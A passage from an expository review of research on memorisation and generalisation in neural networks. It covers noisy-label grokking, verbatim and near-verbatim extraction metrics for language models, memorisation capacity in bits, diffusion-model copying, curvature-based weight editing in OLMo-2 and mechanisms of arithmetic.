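Liu and Lu used much heavier noise. They trained networks on about 6,400 sums from a clock with 113 hours, and in the extreme case gave 80% of these a wrong answer. The networks fitted the wrong answers and did badly on new sums. The training data still contained evidence of the rule, though, because the wrong answers were scattered over 112 possibilities. A typical sum had a 20% chance of being given the true answer, but only about a 0.7% chance of being given any particular wrong one.

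To find out whether the networks had learned the rule anyway, Liu and Lu filtered their weights:

1. Take the outgoing weights of one neuron, one for each of the 113 possible answers, and break them down into waves of different frequencies.
2. Find the strongest frequency.
3. Keep only this frequency in the neuron's outgoing and incoming weights, and delete the rest.
4. Repeat for every neuron, and run the network on what remains.

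The filtered network was almost perfect on new sums. A network built from the deleted parts kept most of the wrong labels and did poorly on new sums. The original network had therefore learned the rule, but the wrong labels it had stored outweighed the rule in the final answer.

The rule must come from training rather than from the filter, even though whoever uses the filter has to know already that waves solve the problem. Addition works only if the starting point of each neuron's output wave matches the sum of the starting points of its two input waves, and waves that were out of line would cancel. The filter doesn't determine how the waves line up, so training must have lined them up.

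Removing whole neurons worked for Doshi and colleagues but helped much less here. The rule and the noise could be separated by frequency, but they shared many neurons. Whether a network seems to contain two separate parts can therefore depend on how a researcher divides it.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for similar hidden knowledge in image networks. They randomised 80% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits, which changed about 72% of them, and trained a network until it fitted the new labels. The network then got 34% of new digits right. For each label, they then found the main directions in which the activity of one inner layer varied, and they assigned each new image to the label whose directions its activity matched best. This simple classifier got over 80% right, although it used the same corrupted labels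 as the network. On photographs of clothing, the network got about 25% right and the classifier about 75%.

These results are weaker evidence of a learned rule than the filtered sums. The classifier pools many images for each label, which could remove much of the noise by itself, because even in the corrupted digit data about 28% of the images labelled "3" are threes, against about 8% for each other digit. Ketha and Ramaswamy did find that the classifier often worked better on inner layers than on the raw image, so the networks contributed something. But stopping the digit network's training early would have given more than 90% accuracy, so some of what the classifier recovered was knowledge the network had used in its answers earlier in training.

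### Recall that builds on the rule

The networks in *Reason to Rote* had several layers, so researchers could trace how an answer formed across them. In one task, the networks learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had wrong sums. The researchers chose wrong sums that differed from the true ones in every digit, so correct addition could not help to produce them.

By step 4,000 of training, a network gave the true answer to nearly all of the sums with wrong labels, even though it had never seen those answers. It began switching to the wrong answers only after step 5,000. Even when training had finished, the network still worked out the correct sum before replacing it with the memorised answer. When the researchers used the activity at layer 2 to predict the answer's first digit, the prediction matched the true sum about 50% of the time and the memorised answer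 about 10%. One layer later, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

The training data gave 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is actually 7564. Before the network memorised this wrong answer, the neuron that most influenced the error responded strongly to sums in the right range. Afterwards, its response to this one problem dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, while its general pattern of activity changed little. The network stored the exception as a small local change to a neuron that otherwise helped with addition.

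In another task, the networks answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" A network has to identify the mentor first to answer by reasoning, but it needs only the question to give a memorised wrong name. When the researchers erased the mentor from the network's internal activity, its recall of wrong names also got worse, though less than its reasoning. The parts of the network needed for reasoning appeared to be a subset of those needed for recall.

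### Are there just two circuits?

The best argument against a continuum is that memorising and generalising are two separate processes, each carried out by its own circuit, and that the apparent spectrum is only the ratio between them. Similarly, the shades of grey in a printed photograph are only black ink on white paper. Doshi and colleagues' experiments with removing neurons directly support this view.

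Research on in-context learning adds to it. In-context learning means working out a task from the examples in a prompt. A model can do this with a general method, or by recognising one of the tasks it was trained on. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) varied the number of training tasks and found a sharp switch at about 94. Below it, models memorised the tasks; above it, they developed the general circuit. Few ended up in between. The paper describes the output near the switch as a weighted mixture,

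answer ≈ θ × (answer of one circuit) + (1 − θ) × (answer of the other).

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning* (2024) explains why one circuit tends to dominate. Each circuit learns from the remaining error, so the one that gets ahead leaves the other with less to learn from. A small difference in learning speed can therefore determine which one dominates. But the theory assumes that the circuits are independent, and the paper acknowledges that a clear distinction between them may be impossible for more natural tasks.

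The findings of *Reason to Rote* are hard to reconcile with this account. Erasing an intermediate step of the reasoning impaired recall, which should not have happened if recall had its own circuit. In those networks, recall worked more like a correction to the result of the general calculation than like a separate process competing with it.

Differences in network design may explain part of the disagreement. Doshi and colleagues removed neurons from networks with a single hidden layer, where a neuron that stores a wrong sum has no earlier result to use. The networks in *Reason to Rote* had four or eight layers, so later layers could use the results of earlier ones. The amount of noise also differed, at 35% for Doshi and colleagues and 5% in *Reason to Rote*.

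The kernel methods of Farné and colleagues show that learning a rule and storing facts can be distinct functions without having separate parts. The aρ term carries the rule and the bρ² term stores the facts, but both use the same weights w, so deleting a weight could not remove only one function.

The objection is therefore right that the rule and the stored exceptions are different things in these experiments, but the claim that each always has its own circuit goes too far. Even in a pure mixture, a single answer could be a matter of degree, since θ can take any value between 0 and 1. Finding two kinds of mechanism is also less surprising when the training labels come in exactly two kinds. English verbs like "sing" and "ring" would be a harder test because they share a pattern that most verbs don't follow.

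### Which comes first?

Grokking networks memorise before they generalise, but the networks in *Reason to Rote* generalised first. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, also found that generalisation came first. They trained small language models on an invented grammar with 60 words, and measured how many bits each model needed to encode a six-word sentence. A model that has learned nothing needs 35.4 bits. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but has memorised none of the training sentences, needs 20.9. Any figure below 20.9 must come from memorising particular sentences.

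Early in training, the figures for familiar and new sentences fell together towards 20.9. The smallest model stayed close to that level. In the largest, the figure for familiar sentences dropped below it while the figure for new ones rose, so this memorisation was not benign. The training regime was extreme, with about 128 passes over the data and no regularisation. Wang and colleagues call the boundary between the two stages gradual, but their curves average thousands of sentences and would look smooth even if the model stored one sentence at a time.

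Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, offer a way to reconcile the two orders. They measured how long a network took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen modular division problems, and how long a network of the same size took to fit an equal number of random labels, which it could only memorise. Small networks were slow to memorise, so they found the rule first and showed no delay. Larger ones memorised faster and then grokked. Grokking began at roughly the size where the two times crossed.

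How long a network took to memorise the labels depended almost entirely on how much of its storage capacity they would fill. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, a network needs about 37 passes over the data when the labels would fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 when they would fill half. A network that could store the whole training set may therefore still find the rule before it has time to memorise the set, as several did.

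On this account, the order in which a network learns the rule and memorises examples depends on how hard the rule is to find. Wang and colleagues' models picked up their grammar early, whereas the wave solution to modular arithmetic takes a long time to form. Networks also vary in when they fit wrong labels. Jiang and colleagues found that image networks learned them last, but in Liu and Lu's experiments the networks fitted wrong sums slightly faster than correct ones at the very start. Liu and Lu suggest this happened because they computed each training step from all the examples at once, which can give the wrong labels more influence.

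The order of events above is for one network training on a fixed dataset. When separate networks are trained on datasets of different sizes, more data generally favours the rule, as ungrokking shows when the dataset shrinks. With enough data, networks can learn the rule without memorising first. Song and Ye predicted from their formulas that on clocks with more than about 168 hours, no size of network would grok consistently. At 197 and 199 hours, none of the sizes they tried grokked in all ten runs.

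Wang and colleagues' models learned the general pattern early in training, a result they contrast with an account by Morris and colleagues in which models generalise only once they have filled their capacity. The apparent conflict may come from confusing two comparisons. A network can approach its capacity by training for longer on the same examples, or because its training set contains more of them. If the account is about larger training sets, each network could still learn the general pattern early in its own training.

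## How much of a text or image a model stores

Outside controlled experiments, researchers measure what a language model has stored by testing whether it can reproduce a passage from its training data, or by estimating how many bits of information it holds about the passage.

### The yes-or-no test

The usual test of verbatim recall takes a passage from the training data, often 100 tokens long, and gives the model the first half. The model then continues the text, choosing the most probable token at each step. If the result matches the second half exactly, the passage counts as memorised. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) calls this the standard metric in research and in the reports companies publish with new models.

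A passage can fail the test because of a single token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe such a passage for the Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. The model's first 36 tokens match the original. The correct 37th token has only the second-highest probability, so the model picks another and its text diverges. Given the correct token there, the model would have completed the passage, because it ranked every later token first.

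Many chatbots draw each token at random, with better odds for more likely tokens, instead of following this fixed rule. When the Pythia model draws from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, it produces the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

This probability, q, is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 99%, q is 61%. If each has 90%, q is only 0.5%. Researchers can calculate q by running the model once over the passage, without generating any text. The chance of at least one exact reproduction in n tries is then

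1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For q = 1% and n = 100, this is 63%. For the Pythia passage, 17 tries give a 95% chance.

The memorisation score averages over many networks, whereas q is a graded measurement of one passage in one model. A graded q does not imply that the model's memory of each word is graded, since a single token made the Pythia passage fail the yes-or-no test.

### Counting near-copies

Exact matching also misses copies with a changed comma or a missing word. Edit distance measures how far such a copy is from the original by counting the fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one into the other.

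In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 1 13B, an early model from Meta, reproduces one 50-token passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly in 14% of tries. The model fails the yes-or-no test on this passage because choosing the most likely token at each step produces text that differs slightly from the book. Counting every continuation within an edit distance of 5 raises the rate to at least 72%.

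The figure is a minimum because it can miss some near-copies. There are too many to check them all, since replacing just two of the 50 tokens allows more than a trillion variants. Cooper and colleagues therefore build continuations one token at a time, keep only the 20 most likely at each step, and add up the probabilities of the near-copies they find.

They applied both changes to OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, using 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in those data. The table gives the share of passages that counted as memorised.

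| Condition | Exact match | Within 5 edits |
|---|---|---|
| First-choice continuation matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| At least a 0.1% chance per try | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The loosest criterion identifies about four times as many memorised passages as the usual test. It still identifies almost none in articles written after the model's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have produced the extra passages by chance.

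The usual test also misses more in larger models, so comparing models by exact recall alone would understate how much more the larger one has memorised. For *The Great Gatsby*, the number of passages that count as memorised only when near-copies are allowed rose from 76 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 1,606 in the 70-billion version. For 1,289 of the latter, the chance of an exact copy was zero, because at least one of the passage's tokens was not among the 40 that the model could draw from.

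### When a match is evidence of memory

Looser criteria find more memorised passages, but they can also count text that a good model could have predicted without memorising it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by running the same test on similar text the model cannot have seen.

One test compared 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in OLMo 2 32B's training data with 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. When the model had to supply only 10 tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, so prediction alone could account for roughly a quarter of the training matches. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the second figure was text that was probably in the training data.

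The prompt also matters. Some researchers search for an unusual prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and treat success as a sign of memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found such a prompt for a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended.

The test for whole books compared each book with a later, unseen book by the same author. Quotations from older works were removed from the later book, and the highest probability the model gave to any remaining 50-token stretch became the threshold. Any 50-token stretch of the older book with a higher probability counted as memorised. For *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold was about 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to an average probability of about 38% per token.

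By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book was in passages that someone could expect to get word for word within 100,000 tries. A passage right at the threshold would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of getting it word for word. At a thousand tries a second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Much of what the model retained therefore made the book more predictable without being strong enough to appear in its output.

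The 68.5% figure depends on the two books being equally predictable to a model trained on neither, and one comparison book is weak evidence for that. The result does not depend on the exact threshold, though. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues raised it 100,000-fold, 55.6% of the book still passed. They also found large differences between books, from 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* to almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

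### Memory assembled from inexact duplicates

A model is more likely to memorise a passage that occurs many times in its training data. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much inexact copies contribute:

1. Generate a set of 100-token passages and toss a coin for each. If it lands heads, add the passage and several altered copies to a training set.
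2. Continue training an existing language model on this set.
3. Measure how well the model's probabilities separate the passages that went in from those that stayed out.
4. Repeat the experiment with exact copies, and find how many of them give the same result as the altered ones.

Suppose ten altered copies have the same effect as six exact ones. Each altered copy then counts as 0.6 of an exact copy.

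In four models with roughly one to three billion parameters, a copy's value declined gradually as it became less exact. A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model, and one with half its tokens replaced counted as 0.13 to 0.19. When Shilov and colleagues cut a passage into 20-token pieces and put one random token between them, the copy counted as 0.83. The same pieces scattered separately through the training data counted as only 0.48, so the model had linked the pieces across the gaps. They call this assembly of a passage from overlapping fragments "mosaic memory".

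Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Copies with 10 tokens replaced scored 0.65 when the new words suited the context and 0.54 when they were random. Paraphrases by other language models scored between 0.13 and 0.34, with higher scores for those that kept more of the original wording. A copy whose meaning was spoiled by 15 random tokens still scored 0.43. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models, or models trained this way from the start, might rely more on meaning.

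Inexact copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They chose sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times. On average, each sequence also had about 4,000 near-copies within an edit distance of 14. A near-copy at that distance adds at least 0.6 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. If the effects simply add up, the near-copies contribute as much as at least 2,400 exact copies would, which is more than the 1,000 actual exact copies contribute. These sequences were chosen for being repetitive, so most text will have far fewer near-copies.

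The gradual decline matters because the definition of memorisation covers success that depends on an item "or a near-copy of it", and the experiments show no natural point at which a text stops being a near-copy. For example, SlimPajama includes Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow one template and differ in little more than the name and a few facts. A model that completes one of these articles could be recalling its near-copies or applying a pattern learned from them, and when texts are this similar, the two are hard to distinguish.

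### Measuring memory in bits

A model can use a general skill to reproduce training text exactly. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and supplies the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that outputs these 31 digits may have calculated them rather than stored them.

One way to measure how much of a passage a model stores is to treat memorisation as compression. If a model gives a passage the probability p, a coding method can use the model to store that passage in about −log₂ p bits, so passages the model predicts better need fewer bits. A passage with a probability of 1/8 needs 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 needs 10.

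Some of this saving comes from general knowledge, such as grammar or arithmetic. To remove it, Morris and colleagues use a second model, the reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the data. They define the unintended memorisation of a passage as

bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models available.

One way to estimate how much a trained model stores about a passage is to take the number of bits a reference model needs to encode it and subtract the number needed by whichever of the two models needs fewer. Suppose the reference model needs 100 bits and the trained model needs 70. The trained model then holds 30 bits about the passage beyond general knowledge. If the trained model needed 120 bits, the calculation would subtract the reference model's 100 instead, and the result would be 0.

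A model can hold a good deal of information about a text and still fail every practical test of recall. A 30-bit advantage means that the trained model gives the passage about a billion times the probability that the reference model does. But the remaining 70 bits correspond to a probability of about 10⁻²¹, the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*, so nobody would ever see the model reproduce the passage.

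A reference model that can calculate 2¹⁰⁰ needs few bits to encode the answer, so the unintended memorisation is close to zero whether or not the trained model has stored it.

### Filling models with random strings

To measure how much a model can store in total, Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn with equal probability from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carried 11 bits, and each string 704 bits. Knowing other strings doesn't help predict a new one, so any bits a model saves in encoding a training string must come from memory of that string. The exact probabilities are also known, so no reference model is needed.

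The models had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each one stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off. For one model with 6.86 million parameters, the total levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 complete strings. The total does not show whether the model stored that many strings in full or more of them in part.

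Morris and colleagues measured a storage capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter across models. Each parameter occupied 16 bits of computer memory. Doubling that to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage. These capacity figures are lower bounds, since better training might have let the models store more.

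### What happens with real text

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 64-token passages from the web. These contain patterns, so a model can improve by learning English as well as by storing passages. The model's predictions on unseen text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved once the training set exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that when a model can no longer store passages one by one, it has to save space by using what the passages have in common.

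A small model's unintended memorisation, measured against a larger reference model, also rose and then fell as the dataset grew. The estimation method contributes to the fall, because the estimate for a passage is zero once the small model predicts it worse than the reference model does, even if the small model has stored something about the passage.

Models trained on the smallest datasets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. Those trained on the largest completed training passages and unseen passages at almost the same low rate. Morris and colleagues conclude that these models' successes all came from generalisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that some of the "unseen" passages may have had near-duplicates in the training data. Morris and colleagues had removed exact duplicates, but SlimPajama shows how many near-duplicates can survive such cleaning.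 Some of the completions of unseen passages could therefore have been recall.

### Why a small average leaves room for whole books

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Developers have trained models of this size on 15 trillion tokens. Spread evenly, the capacity comes to about 0.002 bits per token, or one bit for every 520 tokens, so such a model cannot have stored most of its training text.

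A model need not spread its memory evenly, however. Suppose ordinary prose takes 3 bits per token to store in a model with good general knowledge. A novel of 200,000 tokens would then take 600,000 bits, about 1/48,000 of the model's capacity. SlimPajama contains more than 700,000 sequences that each occur at least 1,000 times. At the same rate, storing 100 tokens from each would take less than 1% of the capacity. A model that stores very little of its training data on average could therefore still have near-complete memory of popular books, licences and speeches.

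The same caution applies to Morris and colleagues' formula for how well a simple test, based on a model's loss, can detect whether a passage was in the training data. The formula predicts that the test will do no better than chance on an average passage when a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model has trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, but the prediction for an average passage doesn't extend to one that occurs thousands of times in the training data.

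### How firm is the figure of 3.6 bits?

In other experiments, storage also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but the estimated amount per parameter varies. Song and Ye used a similar method with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) gives an estimate of 0.5 to 1 bit. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied small sets of extra weights added to an existing model and found at least 2 bits per added parameter in one case.

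The length of training explains some of the variation. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, cite experiments in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, while those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit.

Basareh and colleagues question whether the amount a network can store is proportional to its size. They trained very small networks on up to 49,920 random facts, adjusting the training settings for each size and making up to 40,000 passes over the data. The number of facts a network could learn perfectly grew exponentially with its width, which is the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. They attribute the proportional growth found in earlier work to too little training and tuning.

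Their parameter count leaves out the table that holds one such list for every name and relation. This table grew with the number of facts, so the result doesn't show that a fixed number of parameters can hold ever more facts. A parameter stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information. Even at that limit, an 8-billion-parameter model would have less than 0.01 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. Under any of these estimates, it cannot store most of its training text.

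Applying the figure of 3.6 to such a model is still a long extrapolation. The largest model in Morris and colleagues' capacity measurements had about 20 million parameters, 400 times fewer. They also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only to check their formula for detecting training passages. The formula's predictions were mostly close, although in one case it predicted a score of 0.75 and the measured score was 0.71.

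### The choice of reference model

For random strings, researchers know exactly what general knowledge of the data consists of. For real text, they have to choose a reference model to represent that knowledge, and the choice can change how much another model appears to have memorised. For example, a reference model that cannot do arithmetic would need about 103 bits to encode the digits of 2¹⁰⁰. Measured against it, a model that calculates the digits would appear to have memorised almost all of those bits.

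The measure can also miss memorisation if the reference model has stored the same passage. For real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a larger collection that included the smaller model's training data. If both models have stored a famous speech, both can encode it in few bits, so the difference is close to zero and the speech is counted as general knowledge. This is most likely with frequently repeated passages, which are also the ones that models are most likely to store.

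The memorisation score avoids this problem because its comparison networks train without the item. Morris and colleagues note that their definition also covers this approach if the reference is a model trained without the passage. That model's training data would also have to exclude near-copies, which for a famous speech could mean searching the whole training set for every quotation.

### Copies, near-copies and new images

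Image generators make a similar shift from storing examples to producing new ones, but with an unusual stage in between. Most of them are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, trained such models on collections of different sizes, including handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and churches. Each model then generated four times as many images as it had trained on. Pham sorted these into three kinds:

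- A memorised image is very close to a training image.
- A spurious image is not close to any training image, but the model generates nearly the same picture repeatedly.
- A generalised image is close neither to a training image nor to another generated one.

Models mostly produced copies when trained on few images and new images when trained on many. Spurious images became more common around the changeover and then rarer again. Larger models needed more training images to make the change, as one would expect if it depends on how much a model can store.

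Pham explains the three kinds by picturing the model moving downhill across a landscape, with finished images in the hollows. In a simple example, the training data are points on a circle. With two training points, each has its own hollow. With nine, new hollows appear where there is no training point. With 1,000, the hollows have merged into a continuous valley around the circle, and the model can produce a point anywhere along it.

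A spurious image is therefore an intermediate case between memorisation and generalisation. The model returns to it as it would to a stored picture, although it was not in the training data. Each of Pham's examples resembles several training images but differs from all of them in some features. In older memory networks, whose mathematics Pham applies to diffusion models, such false memories can be blends of stored patterns.

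A model's output as a whole shifts gradually from copying to generalising, but individual images are more sharply divided. For a model trained on 7,310 CIFAR-10 images, the distances from generated images to their nearest training images formed two separate peaks, one for copies and one for everything else. The proportions of the different kinds of image change as the training set grows, which fits the view that the apparent spectrum is a mixture of them. The boundary between spurious and generalised images is less certain. Pham found more spurious images near the changeover when the models generated eight times as many images as they had trained on, because a larger sample gives each image more chances to recur.

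## Where recall and general skill lie in a language model's weights

Tests of verbatim recall and estimates in bits measure how much a model has stored, but not where it is stored. In networks trained on sums with some wrong answers, researchers could find the weights that stored the wrong answers because they knew which ones were wrong. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar division between recall and general skill in the weights of a language model trained on ordinary text. They removed the parts of the weights that seemed to hold memorised passages and tested which other abilities got worse.

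### Sharp for one item, flat on average

A model's weights can change in a vast number of directions, where a direction is a particular combination of increases and decreases. Training ends near a low point of the loss, so a small step in any direction leaves the loss about the same or raises it. A step of length d raises it by roughly

½ × c × d²,

where c is the loss curvature in that direction. If c is large, the direction is sharp and even a small step does damage. If c is close to 0, the direction is flat.

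A model that has memorised a passage depends on a precise combination of weights to reproduce it, so a small change to those weights sharply increases the loss on that passage. Earlier studies therefore took sharp curvature in the loss as a sign that a model had memorised an item. Merullo and colleagues instead average the curvature over many items, and in that average memorisation is associated with low curvature.

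Suppose a model stores 1,000 passages, each in its own direction. Each of these directions has a curvature of 100 for its own passage and 0 for the other 999, so its average curvature is 0.1. Another direction carries a rule of grammar that all the passages use, and its curvature is 5 for every passage and therefore 5 on average. The direction that stores a passage is 20 times sharper than the grammar direction for that passage, but 50 times flatter when averaged over all the passages.

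### Removing the flat components

Nobody can compute the full curvature of a model with billions of weights, because it involves every pair of weights. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which treats one weight matrix at a time. A weight matrix is a table of weights that turns one list of numbers into another. We can write it as a sum of components, each of which detects one pattern in the incoming list and adds one pattern to the outgoing list. The approximation is

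curvature of a component ≈ (average squared strength of the pattern it detects) × (average squared sensitivity of the loss to the pattern it adds).

A component therefore ranks high if its input pattern is common in the text and the loss depends strongly on its output.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a smaller model in the same series as OLMo 2 32B:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model and record the two averages for each matrix.
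2. Split the matrix into components and rank them by estimated curvature.
3. Keep the highest-ranked components until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and delete the rest.
4. Do this for two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32 layers, and leave all other weights alone.

Before the edit, the model could continue almost all of a set of memorised web passages word for word. The edit reduced this to 3.4%, and to 16.1% for famous historical quotations. A rival method, BalancedSubnet, learns from a list of memorised passages which weights to switch off. It reduced recall of similar passages to 6.0%, but the model could still complete 60% of the quotations. The curvature ranking needs no such list, although Merullo and colleagues used one to choose which layers to edit.

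The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts each next token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

Memorised and other text used overlapping components, but to different degrees. At layer 22, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the components about 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly. Ranking components by size instead of curvature, without regard to the loss, also worked. Deleting a matrix's smallest components reduced recall to 3.0% for the web passages and 17.5% for the quotations.

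### Recovering true labels in an image classifier

The clearest evidence that flat components store individual items comes from an image model. Merullo and colleagues trained a network with 86 million parameters on ImageNet after giving 10% of the training images random labels. They then removed flat components from its first and last layers.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly labelled images given their random label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
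| Randomly labelled images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Unseen images given their true label | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The training data did not contain the true labels of the randomly labelled images, so the network could only have predicted them from patterns in other images. After the edit, its accuracy on these images was close to its accuracy on unseen images. As in Liu and Lu's filtered networks, the stored labels had been hiding the network's general knowledge.

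*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) models this situation in a simplified mathematical form, with part of each input acting as a "barcode". The barcode carries no information about items in general, but a learner can use it to fit the noise in particular labels. The paper also points out that edits of this type remove a whole class of components, whatever those components hold, so they cannot delete one chosen piece of information.

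### What the edited language model could still do

The edited OLMo-2 7B lost much more of some abilities than of others.

| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, appears in two of these rows. The model's score fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when it had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when it was given the relevant Wikipedia article. The edit therefore damaged the model's recall of facts more than its ability to find an answer in a text.

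Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. The model's accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% from its original level, while its accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed. The ranking of facts by frequency is approximate, because it came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. But one would expect this result from averaging, since common facts contribute to the average more often.

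The same may apply to whole passages. In Merullo and colleagues' sample outputs, the edited model could still continue "We the People of the United States" verbatim, a text that occurs very often, but it could no longer continue "Double, double toil and trouble" correctly. The edit seems to remove what the model rarely uses, which includes most but not all memorised passages.

The damage to arithmetic could be very specific. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both calculated that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse 160, then wrote 20 + 80 + 160 as the last step. The original model gave the correct total, 260, but the edited one gave 220.

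The top figure in the table, 106%, comes from a test on logical expressions built from "and", "or" and "not", where the score rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. I would not read much into this gain. In the example Merullo and colleagues print, both models wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as true. The edited model reaches the right final answer only because it then joins the two parts of the expression with "and" instead of "or".

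### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

To interpret the loss of arithmetic, we need to know how language models do sums. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama 3 8B and three other models on problems such as 226 − 68, which the models had to answer without writing out any steps. They replaced the activity of one neuron at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how far this shifted the model from the right answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each layer of the second half of the model were enough to account for most of its performance.

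Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. Each neuron has a small effect, and together they determine the answer. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises those of answers ending in 8, and a third raises those of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three patterns.

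Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to such a pattern, counting an overlap of at least 60% as a match. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted its pattern, and by less on other problems. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match each problem, brought accuracy close to zero.

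They conclude that the method lies "somewhere in the middle" between an algorithm and memorisation, because the model combines many memorised rules. But memorising a rule is different from memorising an answer. About 26,000 subtraction problems with numbers up to 1,000 have answers between 150 and 180, and a neuron that responds to all of them can help the model solve those that were not in the training data. A model that solves an unseen problem in this way has generalised, even if no single procedure covers every case.

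### More systematic accounts of addition

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found more order in how models add. They studied sums of two numbers below 100 in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used. They found that a model represents a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circular dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. Together, the size and dial positions form a shape like a helix. To add 7 and 8 on the dial with ten marks, the model starts at 7, moves on by 8 and arrives at 5, the last digit of 15. The small networks that grok modular addition use much the same method.

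Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing a model's activity for one of the numbers with the helix they had fitted to it. In GPT-J, the helix was about 86% as effective as the real activity at restoring the right answer. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they accept that a model may use other methods at the same time.

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even answers is following the dial with two marks, and one that responds to answers ending in 8 is following the dial with ten. Researchers still disagree about whether such neurons work together as a single method or contribute separate hints.

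Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. During a sum such as 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the units group's activity with its activity during 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the last digit, the answer should change to 573. In OLMo-2 7B, the model that Merullo and colleagues edited, such swaps produced exactly the expected answer in 44% to 54% of addition problems, depending on the digit.

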